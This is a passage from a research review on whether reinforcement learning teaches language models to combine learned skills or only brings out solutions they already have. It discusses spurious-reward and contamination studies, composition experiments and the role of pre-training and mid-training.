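Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, found that more questions lost a verified success after RL than gained one across the models and tests they examined, though some questions did gain one. These gains are hard to reconcile with the claim that RL never takes a model past what its base can do within the same budget. The larger number of losses agrees with the rest of the evidence that RL mostly narrows a model's answers when training rewards only the final result.

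### Random rewards and leaked tests

Much of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which can be misleading, as Shao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. A random reward contains no information about which solutions are right, so the improvement must have come from something the model already had, and it looks like pure elicitation.

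Shao and colleagues attribute this effect to clipping, which limits how far each RL update can change the model and favours behaviour that is already common. In this model, that behaviour includes reasoning in the style of computer code. The same treatment often did nothing for Llama or OLMo models. A follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes an irrelevant prompt that, without any training, improved the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claim of better reasoning through RL should at least show that the trained model beats the base model with a few examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

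The other main explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, reports that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random and incorrect rewards produced small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding the opposite of the right answer made performance collapse. The paper concludes that correct rewards helped the model carry over its accurate single-step arithmetic to the new problems, which is much closer to composition than to recall.

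*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs inside the model that training on spurious rewards activates memorised answers. The signs appeared on MATH-500 but not on LiveMathBench, where accuracy improved only slightly. Qwen3-8B, a later model, showed the same pattern of contamination, but Llama and OLMo did not.

Memorisation may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its choices, which can bring out ability that it already had. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, noting that these gains have also appeared in models outside the Qwen family and that the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

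The possible leak matters most for the results of Yue and colleagues that rely on Qwen and older tests. If the base model remembers a test problem, it will probably solve it at least once in a few hundred attempts, leaving RL little to add. Minerva, on which their 32-billion-parameter base model did well, is one of the two tests on which *Spurious Rewards Paradox* found the most dramatic changes under spurious rewards. But Yue and colleagues saw the same crossing with Llama-3.1-8B, and also in programming, on problems published between August 2024 and January 2025. Contamination may exaggerate their result, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

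### Observations that would separate selection from composition

A decisive test needs problems whose solutions could not have been in the pre-training text. Researchers could then compare how often a base model solves whole problems with how often it gets the individual steps right. Suppose a problem has three steps and the model, given the right intermediate result, both chooses and performs each step correctly half the time. If it assembles its solutions from these steps, it should solve about one problem in eight. If it solves most of them, it is probably recalling solutions or using a shortcut, and its score should fall when researchers change the numbers or the wording. The one-in-eight figure assumes that the steps succeed independently, so only a large departure from it would be informative.

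If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, extra attempts should help the base model catch up with the RL-trained model. On the compositions that Yuan and colleagues withheld from training, the RL-trained model's lead instead grew all the way to 1,024 attempts. The lead might still shrink with many more attempts, but within that budget, greater reliability alone doesn't explain the difference between the models.

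Training on some combinations and testing on others would show whether RL had reinforced particular solutions or a way of choosing steps. Producing a stored solution more often doesn't help the model with a different combination of the same primitives, but getting better at choosing the next step should. Researchers would also need to train a copy of the same model with random rewards and give another copy a few worked examples in its prompt. If either copy did as well on the new combinations as the model trained with correct rewards, that model's success would not be evidence that correct rewards had taught it to compose.

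## How much practice at combining is needed once the parts are mastered

The most direct test of Hase's conjecture is to teach a model every primitive a task needs, check that it has learned them, and then vary how much practice it gets at combining them. Several groups ran such tests in 2026. Without any combined examples, most of their models could not combine primitives they had learned well, and more practice on the primitives did not help. A few hundred combined examples often helped a lot, but mainly on problems about as deep as the examples.

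### Three kinds of starting model

Qu argues that nobody can say in general whether RL teaches new abilities or only strengthens old ones, because the answer depends on the model that RL starts from. Full-solution support and primitive coverage together describe that starting point, and they give three regimes:

- *Amplification.* Support and coverage are both high. RL makes existing successes more frequent, so pass@1 should rise much more than pass@k at large k.
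- *Composition-limited.* Coverage is high but support is low. If training works, pass@1 and pass@k at large k should both rise. Ordinary RL may never find a success to reward, in which case the model needs worked compositions, easier problems or rewards for intermediate steps.
- *Acquisition-limited.* Support and coverage are both low. The model needs to learn the missing primitives before or alongside RL.

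If a model has high support but low coverage, Qu suspects a problem with the measurement. The model may be solving the task in a way the tester did not anticipate, it may have memorized the answers, or the tests of the primitives may be bad. The boundaries between regimes depend on how many attempts RL will make, so Qu asks researchers to set their thresholds before training and then check how much the choice matters.

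A problem's coverage is the success rate of its least reliable primitive, which makes it sensitive to noise. Suppose a problem has ten primitives, the model performs each with 95% reliability, and the tester tries each one 20 times. More than half the time, at least one primitive will score 85% or less by chance. Coverage also ignores the number of steps, even though ten steps with 95% reliability will all succeed only 60% of the time. Qu therefore recommends reporting average success rates as well.

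A further measurement, the *handoff curve*, shows where a model gets stuck. The tester gives the model the first t steps of a correct solution and measures the probability H(t) that it finishes the problem. The *composition gap* is the improvement over working alone:

G(t) = H(t) − H(0)

The model described earlier, which performs every step perfectly but picks the right next one only a tenth of the time, has an H(0) of 0.01% and an H(3) of 10% on a four-step problem. A model that always picks the right step but performs it correctly only half the time also has a large gap, from 6% to 50%. To tell them apart, Qu suggests comparing different kinds of help. Naming the next operation would help only the first model, because the second already chooses correctly.

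### Two operations, three small models

Qu tested the framework with two operations, f and g, on five-digit strings. Each problem combined two to four operations, including both f and g. Qu fine-tuned three small models on f and g separately until they performed each almost perfectly, then gave some copies 100 or 300 worked compositions. All the copies then went through the same RL, which rewarded an attempt only if every step was correct. The table shows success on 150 new problems, with the results after RL averaged over three runs.

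| Model | Composition examples | pass@1 before RL | pass@64 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6% | 18% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75% | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 5% | 7% | 31% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19% | 53% | 87% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 48% | 50% |
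| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 55% | 63% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Without composition examples, the two Qwen models performed the primitives perfectly but gained nothing from RL. This is strong evidence that mastering the primitives alone is not enough for a model of this size. But 300 short composition examples, which is very light supervision, were nearly enough for Gemma even without RL.

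Gemma also improved without any composition examples, although it initially scored zero on the test. Qu later found in the training logs that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, a success rate of roughly one in 20,000 attempts. At that rate, a test of 150 problems with 64 attempts at each would have nearly a two-in-three chance of producing no successes, so the zero did not show that Gemma lacked support. Qu gives this count only for Gemma, so we don't know how close the Qwen models were to a first success.

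Qu also fine-tuned models on f alone, so that g appeared only in compositions. With 100 compositions, these models still scored 0% after RL, and with 300 they reached 17% to 40%. Models that had learned both operations reached 87% to 99% with 300 compositions. Learning both primitives first made the combined examples much more useful, as Hase's conjecture would suggest.

Coverage was still a poor guide in one comparison between two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first had learned only f and then seen 300 compositions. It scored 1% on g alone and had a pass@64 of 9%. The second had learned both operations and seen 100 compositions. It scored 100% on g and had a pass@64 of 7%. After RL, the first copy, which had seemed to lack g, reached a pass@1 of 40%, against 31% for the second. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not show that coverage predicts anything beyond what support already predicts.

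The task is also very small. Two operations allow only 22 mixed sequences of two to four steps, so 100 examples could include each sequence several times. The experiment measures how many examples a model needs before it can combine f and g on new strings, but it provides little evidence about new combinations of a larger set of primitives.

### Practising operations and practising sequences

He and colleagues compared the two kinds of practice. They trained one copy of a model with RL on single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3]. They trained another on sequences of operations, where it had to update the list after each one and give the final result. The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the tasks covered lists and four other common data structures. The models trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and were tested on problems of length up to 30. Length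 meant the initial size of the data structure and, for sequences, also the number of operations.

He and colleagues used three levels of difficulty:

1. *A long chain of one operation*, such as repeated insertion. The model has to stay correct for many steps. RL on single operations helped slightly with these chains, and RL on sequences helped much more.
2. *A chain that mixes insertion and deletion.* The model also has to switch between operations. RL on single operations brought little or no improvement, and this was also true of OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.
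3. *A branching task*, in which the model splits a list into smaller and smaller parts, calculates a summary of each and merges the summaries. It has to retrieve results from much earlier in its work. All the models were almost perfect on the separate operations. The model that had practised only those operations soon fell to near zero as the lists grew. The model that had practised the whole task did much better, but its accuracy also dropped sharply.

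RL on sequences also improved single operations, or at least did not harm them. The comparison is slightly uneven because both copies trained for the same number of steps, but each sequence contained five to ten operations, so the copy trained on sequences got more practice at them. On the mixed task, however, the two copies were about equally good at single operations, so the extra practice cannot explain why only one copy could chain them.

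The paper also proves a bound on how far skill at single operations carries over. Let ε be the model's average error rate in single-operation practice. For a chain of T operations,

P(the chain fails) ≤ C_T × ε

where C_T measures how much more often a situation arises in whole chains than in single-operation practice. C_T is at least T, and it grows when chains lead to situations that the practice rarely included, such as deleting from a list that several insertions have just changed. For example, suppose a model inserts the numbers 1 to 20 into an empty list, one at a time, and goes wrong only on the last insertion. Its error rate on single insertions is 5%, but it fails every complete chain.

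In the branching task, the model often has several operations it could do next and must choose one. Single-operation exercises don't include that choice, so even perfect accuracy on them doesn't guarantee accuracy on whole chains. The bound shows why skill at the parts may fail to carry over to whole chains, but it does not rule out transfer. Skill carries over more easily from whole chains to the parts. If a wrong first step always ruins the chain, a model that often gets that step wrong cannot do well on whole chains.

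In a small pilot study of tool use, where the model turns a request into calls to computer functions, He and colleagues found the same asymmetry. A model trained on 300 requests that each needed one call did not generalise well to requests that needed several. Training on 300 requests that each needed several calls worked for both kinds of request. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues saw no clear benefit to a combined task from further RL on its separate skills, and transfer from separate mathematical skills was weak in *OMEGA*.

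The practice that worked took only 30 steps, each with 128 problems and five attempts per problem. That is 19,200 attempts in total, about an eighth as many as in Yuan's main experiment. But practice on sequences did not teach the model primitives it lacked. After training on ordinary search trees, the model improved only slightly on a two-dimensional version that also required it to split a set of points. Training on the two-dimensional task itself helped far more.

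### Chess positions in two notations

Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, found an even starker failure with fine-tuning alone. The model had to write down a chess position after a given move. A position can be written as a compact line of letters and digits, known as FEN, or as a diagram with eight rows of eight characters. Qwen3-8B works much better with diagrams. It got 61% of positions exactly right after fine-tuning to go directly from one FEN line to the next, compared with 91% after fine-tuning to translate the line into a diagram, make the move there and translate back.

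They then trained the model on the three parts of this route separately: translating FEN into a diagram, making a move on a diagram, and translating a diagram into FEN. On the full route, it got 0.3% of positions exactly right, or 0.4% when the three kinds of exercise used different positions.

Partial scores suggest that the separately trained models did more than omit a step. A chess move changes at most two rows of the board, so copying the old position unchanged would get at least six of the eight rows right, but these models averaged about five. Before this training, Qwen3-8B often translated FEN into a diagram without being told to when asked for the best move. The separate exercises may have damaged the model's existing ability to combine skills, much as heavy practice on single functions may have done in Yuan's experiment. If so, the near-zero score makes pre-trained models look worse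 at combining skills than they are. Retesting each of the three parts in the same models would show whether they could still do each one.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) found that when fine-tuning had left out certain primitives, the model could acquire them later only through compositions that used them, not through isolated exercises. Fine-tuning on sequences of two or three steps also generalised better than fine-tuning on single steps, even in tests of single steps. Qu's models that used g inside compositions but not alone fit this pattern, as do the networks of Zhang and colleagues, which could use a fact as the second step of a question only if they had already used it in that position. "Mastering a primitive" therefore seems to mean different things in different settings, and a model that performs a primitive perfectly in an isolated exercise may still be unable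 to use it in a chain.

### Examples that really need two steps

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, asked which combined examples are worth showing a model. They used a small programming language with 119 primitives for transforming coloured grids. The model sees a few grids before and after a transformation and must write the program that produced the change. Unlike the prompts in the experiments with strings and data structures, these prompts do not name the operations.

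Many two-step programs can be replaced by a single step. Flipping a grid top to bottom and then left to right, for example, gives the same result as the single primitive that rotates it by 180 degrees. Ma and Anand call such a program *reducible*. A program that recolours a grid and then rotates it is *irreducible*, because no single primitive does both. Ma and Anand removed reducible programs by comparing each program's behaviour with that of tens of thousands of shorter ones.

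An irreducible program can still be a bad example if the grids shown with it allow a simpler explanation. If every grid happens to look the same after rotation, recolouring alone accounts for what the model sees. Ma and Anand therefore also chose grids that ruled out every shorter program. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on single-primitive programs plus two-step programs of each kind, and measured pass@64 on new two-step problems:

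| Two-step programs in fine-tuning | Grids chosen to rule out shorter programs | Grids not chosen this way |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Reducible | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The original model scored zero. Adding more single-primitive programs, or two-step programs picked at random, gave 2.2% at most. Adding irreducible programs with carelessly chosen grids gave 6.9%. Ma and Anand conclude that examples must pass both tests, but 6.9% is well above the roughly 1% they treat as noise, so the model did learn something from these programs.

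With suitable two-step examples, the model improved quickly. Pass@64 rose steadily from zero to 33.6% as the number of examples grew to 250. The successes involved 139 of the 427 pairs of primitives in the test. Ma and Anand take this as evidence that the model had not just memorised pairs. But 250 examples could include that many pairs, so only successes on pairs absent from the examples count as evidence against memorisation.

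They also replaced some of the good examples with ones that had a one-step solution, keeping the total at 100. When 16%, 30%, 54% and 77% of the examples had this flaw, the scores were 14.7%, 13.4%, 10.6% and 3.6%. Ma and Anand say that flawed examples actively destroy what the model learns from the others, but the drop may only reflect the loss of good examples. These fell from 84 to 23, and the score stayed at about a fifth of a percentage point per good example throughout.

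The benefit hardly extended to deeper programs. Ma and Anand added three-step examples to the fine-tuning data and tested the model at three depths:

| Test problems (pass@64) | No three-step examples | 250 three-step examples | 500 three-step examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 20.4% | 24.4% | 28.2% |
| Three steps | 1.0% | 9.2% | 10.6% |
| Four steps | 1.4% | 3.0% | 2.4% |

Three-step examples helped with two-step problems, but two-step examples barely helped with three-step problems. Extra steps make this task especially hard because the model has to find the program. With 119 primitives, there are up to 14,161 ordered pairs and about 1.7 million ordered triples, although many do not fit together. When the prompt specifies the operations, each extra step only adds one more operation to carry out.

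RL produced no two-step solutions when applied to a model fine-tuned only on single primitives. When applied to a model trained on two-step examples, it raised pass@64 by 2.1 percentage points but made no difference at 256 or more attempts. Three-step and four-step scores stayed flat under two RL algorithms. Fine-tuning on 2.5 times as many examples did as well as RL.

These results fit Qu's framework, since a score of 1% on three-step problems is no better than noise and there were almost no correct answers for RL to reward. A better test would apply RL on three-step problems to the model that already solves about 10% of them. It is also less certain here than in Qu's experiment that the model had mastered the primitives. The smallest set of single-primitive programs had 550 examples, fewer than five per primitive, so the model may have failed some two-step problems because it didn't recognise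 one of the steps.

### Why RL sometimes teaches composition

Yuan and colleagues used RL to teach a model to combine functions that it had learned only one at a time. *Select and Improve* did not get this result and describes its own finding as in tension with theirs. The table compares these experiments with the newer ones. "None" means that the experimenters gave the model no practice at combining before RL, although pre-training may have given it some.

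| Study | Model size (parameters) | Practice at combining before RL | Problems in RL | Effect of RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 8 billion | None | Pairs of named functions | From 5% to 30% on chains of three |
| He and colleagues | 4 billion | None | 5–10 named operations | Large gains, also on longer chains |
| Qu, Gemma | 1 billion | None | 2–4 named operations | From 0% to 48% |
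| Qu, both Qwen models | 1.5 and 1.7 billion | None | 2–4 named operations | None |
| *Select and Improve* | 1.5 billion | None | Chains of 3–5 sub-problems | None |
| *Select and Improve* | 1.5 billion | Two-part chains | Chains of 3–5 sub-problems | Large gains |
| Ma and Anand | 8 billion | None | Programs to be worked out from grids | None |
| Ma and Anand | 8 billion | Two-step programs | Programs to be worked out from grids | Small gain, no greater depth |

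Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since RL worked for a model with 1 billion parameters and failed for one with 8 billion. The support a model starts with explains more of it. Yuan's model already solved about 5% of three-function chains without RL on pairs, so it must have solved pairs often enough for RL to reward them. The models in *Composition-RL* solved 40% to 70% of three-question chains before they practised on chains. Some of the best-known successes therefore began with a fair amount of support by Qu's measure.

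The depth of the training problems affects support too. Yuan's RL began with pairs, whereas the RL in *Select and Improve* began with chains of three to five sub-problems. A model that correctly passes the answer of one sub-problem to the next a tenth of the time, and makes no other mistakes, will solve one in ten two-part chains but only one in 1,000 four-part chains. With eight attempts per problem, as in *Select and Improve*, RL would find a correct solution to fewer than one in a hundred four-part problems. The model in that study might have learned to chain sub-problems if RL had started with pairs.

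RL needs the model to succeed on the problems it trains on, but these may be easier than the ones researchers care about. In Park and colleagues' Countdown experiments, the model almost never used a withheld pattern on the puzzles that required it until RL on other puzzles taught it to. Rewarding Yuan's model for short chains likewise made it better at long ones.

Support is only a partial explanation, because it determines whether RL can start, not what the model will learn. Another experiment in *Select and Improve* shows how quickly RL can work when the model only needs to learn to choose between complete methods. Through fine-tuning, a model learned to solve arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar notation by working either forwards from the starting number or backwards from the result. Each method suited one type of problem, but the model chose between them at random. RL taught it to match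 the method to the problem in about 40 training steps, and by the end of training its accuracy on problems of six to nine steps rose from 47% to 96%. Models that knew only one method ended at 51% and 58%.

This makes the same study's failure with chains of sub-problems more surprising. Its model had already practised sequences of two to five arithmetic operations within a single problem, yet it did not learn to use the answer to one problem in another. Practice at one kind of chaining did not carry over to a closely related kind, although Yuan and colleagues found some transfer from strings to Countdown. Anyone who thinks composing is a single general skill has to explain why the two results differ.

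### An experiment that could reconcile the results

These studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can only suggest explanations. A better experiment would teach roughly thirty invented operations to one family of models in several sizes. Thirty operations give 900 ordered pairs, enough to keep most of them out of all training. The researchers would test each operation separately. They would also test the original models on combined problems, with the definitions in the prompt, to find out whether practising the operations one at a time damages an existing ability to combine them.

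They would then vary the number of worked combinations, from none to a thousand, and whether the prompt names the operations or the model has to infer them from examples. All the models would get the same RL on two-step problems. The researchers would estimate starting support on those training problems, using at least as many attempts as the model makes during RL.

One group of models should get rewards but no worked combinations. The researchers would first give these models every step except the last, then gradually withdraw the help, so that RL always had some successes to reinforce. If these models learned to combine operations as well as models that had seen worked combinations, then Qu's Qwen models and the models in *Select and Improve* probably failed because they never found a first success. If they stopped improving once the help was gone, then models need to be shown worked combinations.

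The withheld pairs would test the three positions. On Hase's view, a handful of worked combinations should be enough, even for operations the model has never seen together. If composing is a skill that needs practice, success on the withheld pairs should rise slowly with the amount of practice, regardless of which operations were practised. A sceptic would expect success mainly on pairs that closely resemble the practised ones.

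## Whether the parts have to come from pre-training

Models can learn some primitives after pre-training. Yuan and colleagues taught a model their string functions entirely in fine-tuning, and RL could still teach it to combine them. Qu's models also learned f and g in fine-tuning, and most of them combined the two well after 300 worked compositions and some RL. But all these models had been pre-trained on an enormous amount of text, which may have contributed something other than the primitives.

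To measure that contribution, researchers have to change the pre-training and keep the later training fixed. Pre-training could supply three different things:

- *primitives*, such as f and g;
- *habits of combining*, such as passing one step's result to the next, or checking a result and going back;
- *worked examples of the combinations themselves*, such as solved cases of f(g(x)).

Hase's conjecture is about the primitives and, less explicitly, the habits. If the worked examples matter most, models may largely be recalling solutions, as sceptics suspect.

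### Pre-training against specialised designs

After Lake and Baroni published SCAN, many researchers designed networks specifically to solve it. Furrer, van Zee and colleagues compared these designs with ordinary pre-training in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020). They took T5, a Google language model pre-trained to fill in missing words, and fine-tuned it on SCAN and on CFQ, the dataset of questions and database queries. They also trained the smallest T5, which has 60 million parameters, from random weights.

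The pre-trained copy did significantly better on CFQ than the copy without pre-training. On SCAN's hardest test, in which "jump" appears in training only on its own, pre-training raised accuracy to nearly 100%, almost as high as the specialised networks. Those networks had an advantage only on the task that inspired their design. When Furrer and colleagues tried two specialised designs on CFQ, neither did significantly better than general-purpose networks.

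Their explanation is that pre-training puts similar words close together in the model's internal representations, so the model can substitute one for another. This fits Lake and Baroni's 2017 finding that their network's representation of "jump" was not close to that of any other verb. On this account, pre-training supplied a better representation of the word itself. But ordinary English also contains phrases like "jump twice", so the pre-trained model had probably seen "jump" combined with other words, which the test was meant to prevent.

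Pre-training lowered accuracy by 8.5% on average when the test commands called for longer action sequences than the training commands, and on CFQ it helped only with lengths that had appeared in training. The best CFQ score rose from 18.9% to 42.1%, but Furrer and colleagues also had to simplify the query format to achieve this. Pre-training of that period therefore helped models put familiar words into new places much more than it helped them produce longer sequences. Two years later, least-to-most prompting solved SCAN's length test with a much larger model.

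### Practice at combining without language

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a small network with no language pre-training on a changing stream of composition tasks. They reported that it could combine known parts as systematically as people do, and presented this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

In an earlier version of the method, which Lake published in 2019, the network receives a few commands with their meanings in each training task and then has to carry out other commands. The meanings change from task to task, so "jump" might mean LOOK in one and RUN in the next. Memorising a meaning for "jump" therefore doesn't help, and the network has to get the meanings from the examples in each task and combine them. When it later receives the true meanings, it can solve the SCAN test with "jump", although it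 was never trained on combining "jump" with its true meaning.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar result with pairs of colours and animals. After training on many related tasks, a network inferred rules from a few examples and applied them to pairs not among the examples.

These results suggest that pre-trained models may instead succeed because ordinary text gives them a lot of practice at combining skills. A story introduces a character and then puts her in new situations, and a program defines a function and then calls it inside other functions. If so, Hase is right that pre-training made the difference for today's models, but another source of practice could have the same effect. This explanation is also close to the view that models must learn to compose, except that it places much of the learning before post-training.

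A drawback of the method, as Furrer and colleagues point out, is that someone has to construct a family of tasks closely related to the target task. A network that practises on commands like SCAN's learns to combine parts within that family. Pre-training text is less well organised for this purpose but covers far more kinds of combination, and the experiments with small networks cannot show whether that variety can replace deliberately designed tasks.

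### Worked solutions in the pre-training text

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, studied what happens when pre-training includes complete solutions. They trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, usually on general mathematical text plus varying amounts of three sets of solved problems:

- TinyGSM has 12.3 million primary-school problems, solved by short programs.
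- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million school and competition problems, also solved by code but in a different format.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million school and competition problems, solved in prose.

Because the formats differ, the researchers could tell which set a model was imitating. They then gave the models RL on questions from GSM8K.

RL quickly made each model write nearly all its solutions in one format. For the 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets, this was TinyGSM's format. The change took less than one pass through the questions and coincided with the largest rise in accuracy. Pass@64 fell slightly late in training.

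The amount of each dataset in pre-training could determine which format a model uses after RL. One small model was pre-trained on one pass of TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1. Before RL, it wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. RL shifted it almost entirely to the TinyGSM format, which gave more correct answers. Another model was pre-trained on eight passes of OpenMathInstruct1. It started RL with similar proportions, and its TinyGSM-format solutions were also more accurate, but RL shifted it to the OpenMathInstruct1 format and it ended up less accurate. Both models had the same RL, so the difference must come from pre-training or from chance in the training runs.

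Pre-training also affected how much RL on easy problems helped with harder ones. The table shows the accuracy of four 1-billion-parameter models on MATH-500 before and after RL on GSM8K alone.

| Solved problems in pre-training | Before RL | After RL | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% | 4.8 |
| TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6% | 12.6% | 4.0 |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% | 10.2 |
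| All three sets | 33.4% | 43.8% | 10.4 |

Zhao and colleagues say that the models gained most when their pre-training included either of the OpenMathInstruct sets, which both contain problems modelled on MATH. The table supports this only for OpenMathInstruct2. Adding four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 raised the starting score but did not increase the gain.

The large gains therefore went to models that had been trained on many solved problems like those in the test, as a sceptic would expect. But a model that writes in TinyGSM's format may be recalling a similar program or working out a new one, and the format is little help in telling which. *Echo Chamber* also does not measure primitives separately.

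### Habits of reasoning

Models can also differ in how they approach a problem. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same RL on the number puzzle Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

The researchers looked for four behaviours in the models' solutions: checking results, backtracking from a failed attempt, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target number. Before RL, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did, and its accuracy rose as it checked and backtracked more often. Llama rarely did either at any point.

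To test whether this was the cause, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a small number of Countdown solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed the behaviours. The same RL then brought Llama up to Qwen's level. Fine-tuning on equally long solutions filled with placeholders left it at 30–35%, so length alone was not enough. Solutions with the right behaviours but wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, so Llama was learning the behaviours rather than the answers.

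They then tried to produce the same effect through pre-training on more general text. They selected two groups of pages from a collection of mathematical web pages, one that showed the behaviours and one that mostly lacked them. A larger Qwen model rewrote both groups as questions with reasoning and answers. They continued pre-training one copy of Llama on 8.3 million tokens from the first group and another copy on the same number from the second. After RL on Countdown, the first copy performed about as well as Qwen, while the second improved little. Both groups of pages had the same format and went through the same rewriting, so the behaviours are the most likely reason for the difference.

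This is good evidence that a model can have the primitives it needs and still lack useful habits. Countdown requires only elementary arithmetic, and the second copy was also trained on mathematical text. But Llama learned the habits after its original pre-training, either from a few million tokens of web text or from fine-tuning, so they did not have to come from that pre-training. Gandhi and colleagues also found that these habits were rare in two collections of mathematical web text, so a model may be trained on a great deal of mathematics without learning them.

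The useful habits also had more to do with searching than with composing. When the fine-tuning solutions displayed all four behaviours, RL strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards, which are closer to planning a chain of steps. Countdown rewards trying many expressions until one works. Checking and backtracking might matter less in a task such as f(g(x)), where the prompt specifies the steps.

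### Primitives in an unfamiliar setting

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all of their models' training data. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on computer-generated word problems. To make each problem, a program turns a graph of quantities linked by arithmetic operations into a story about, for example, animals in zoos or schools in a city. The number of operations measures the problem's difficulty. A solution counts as correct only if every step and the final answer are right.

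In one experiment, pre-training covered one setting thoroughly, with problems of 2 to 20 operations. A second setting appeared only in two-operation problems, and the researchers varied how common these were. All the models then had the same RL on 200,000 problems of up to 20 operations, half from each setting.

RL failed to teach the model to solve problems in the second setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data. At 1%, RL worked, even on problems with 20 operations. The model had seen no solutions in the second setting with more than two operations, so it did not need worked examples of the longer combinations in that setting. Its correct solutions to shorter problems mostly followed structures from the first setting, but those with 11 to 20 operations more often had new structures, especially when the model had seen more of the second setting. These new structures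 are hard to explain as recall of particular solutions.

The experiment supports the part of Hase's conjecture about building blocks, with some qualifications. The model had read long solutions in the first setting, so it already had plenty of practice at chaining. Arithmetic is the same in both settings, so a model that has never seen the second setting may be able to add and multiply perfectly well, but probably lacks that setting's vocabulary and the link between its phrases and the operations. One per cent of the 10 billion pre-training tokens is 100 million tokens, which is a lot of practice at two-step problems.

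Most importantly, the experiment varied whether the model had the primitives before RL, not when it learned them. A model with no knowledge of the second setting may fail simply because it produces no successes for RL to reward. To show that pre-training itself matters, researchers would have to train one model on the two-step problems during pre-training and another on the same problems just afterwards, then compare them after the same RL.

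In a second experiment, the pre-training data only included problems with up to 10 operations. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations then raised pass@128 both on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20, by up to 42%. On problems with 10 operations or fewer, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. The pre-training data therefore did not have to contain solutions as long as those the model eventually produced, though it did contain many shorter ones.

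### A stage between pre-training and post-training

*Mid-training* is an intermediate stage in which a model usually continues to learn by predicting text, but from a narrower and often better selection, such as worked mathematics or code. It complicates Hase's conjecture because many models that researchers treat as only pre-trained may also have been mid-trained.

Zhang and colleagues tested how mid-training and RL work together. They started with the model trained on problems of up to 10 operations and divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and RL, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. They counted each RL problem, with six attempts of 2,048 tokens each, as about 20,500 tokens of mid-training.

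On problems with 11 to 14 operations, models did better when all or most of the budget went to mid-training rather than RL. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage included, spending most of the budget on RL and the rest on mid-training worked best, beating RL alone by 10.8%. Models therefore learned combinations of a given length more efficiently from worked solutions, but learned to handle longer ones better from their own attempts.

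The difference between Qwen and Llama may have the same source. Zhang and colleagues cite *OctoThinker* (Wang and others, 2025), in which mid-training on structured reasoning made Llama models perform about as well after RL as stronger Qwen models. The 8.3 million tokens Gandhi used amount to a very short mid-training stage. In all these cases the model acquired something important after its main pre-training, so that stage did not have to supply it.

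The benefit may be smaller for models that already have extensive training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) gave the same SFT to two versions of a recent model, one of which had an extra mid-training stage. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, the version with mid-training scored 63.2% and the other 61.2%, a difference of about ten problems. The lead remained through 20 steps of RL, which the paper calls too few to measure any gain from RL. The result does not show whether the extra stage taught new primitives, habits or solutions.

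### How much pre-training, and of what kind

If RL can combine primitives as soon as a model has them, RL should start to work early in pre-training. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 1-billion-parameter model in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pre-trained the model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then applied the same RL to each copy, using questions similar to those in GSM8K.

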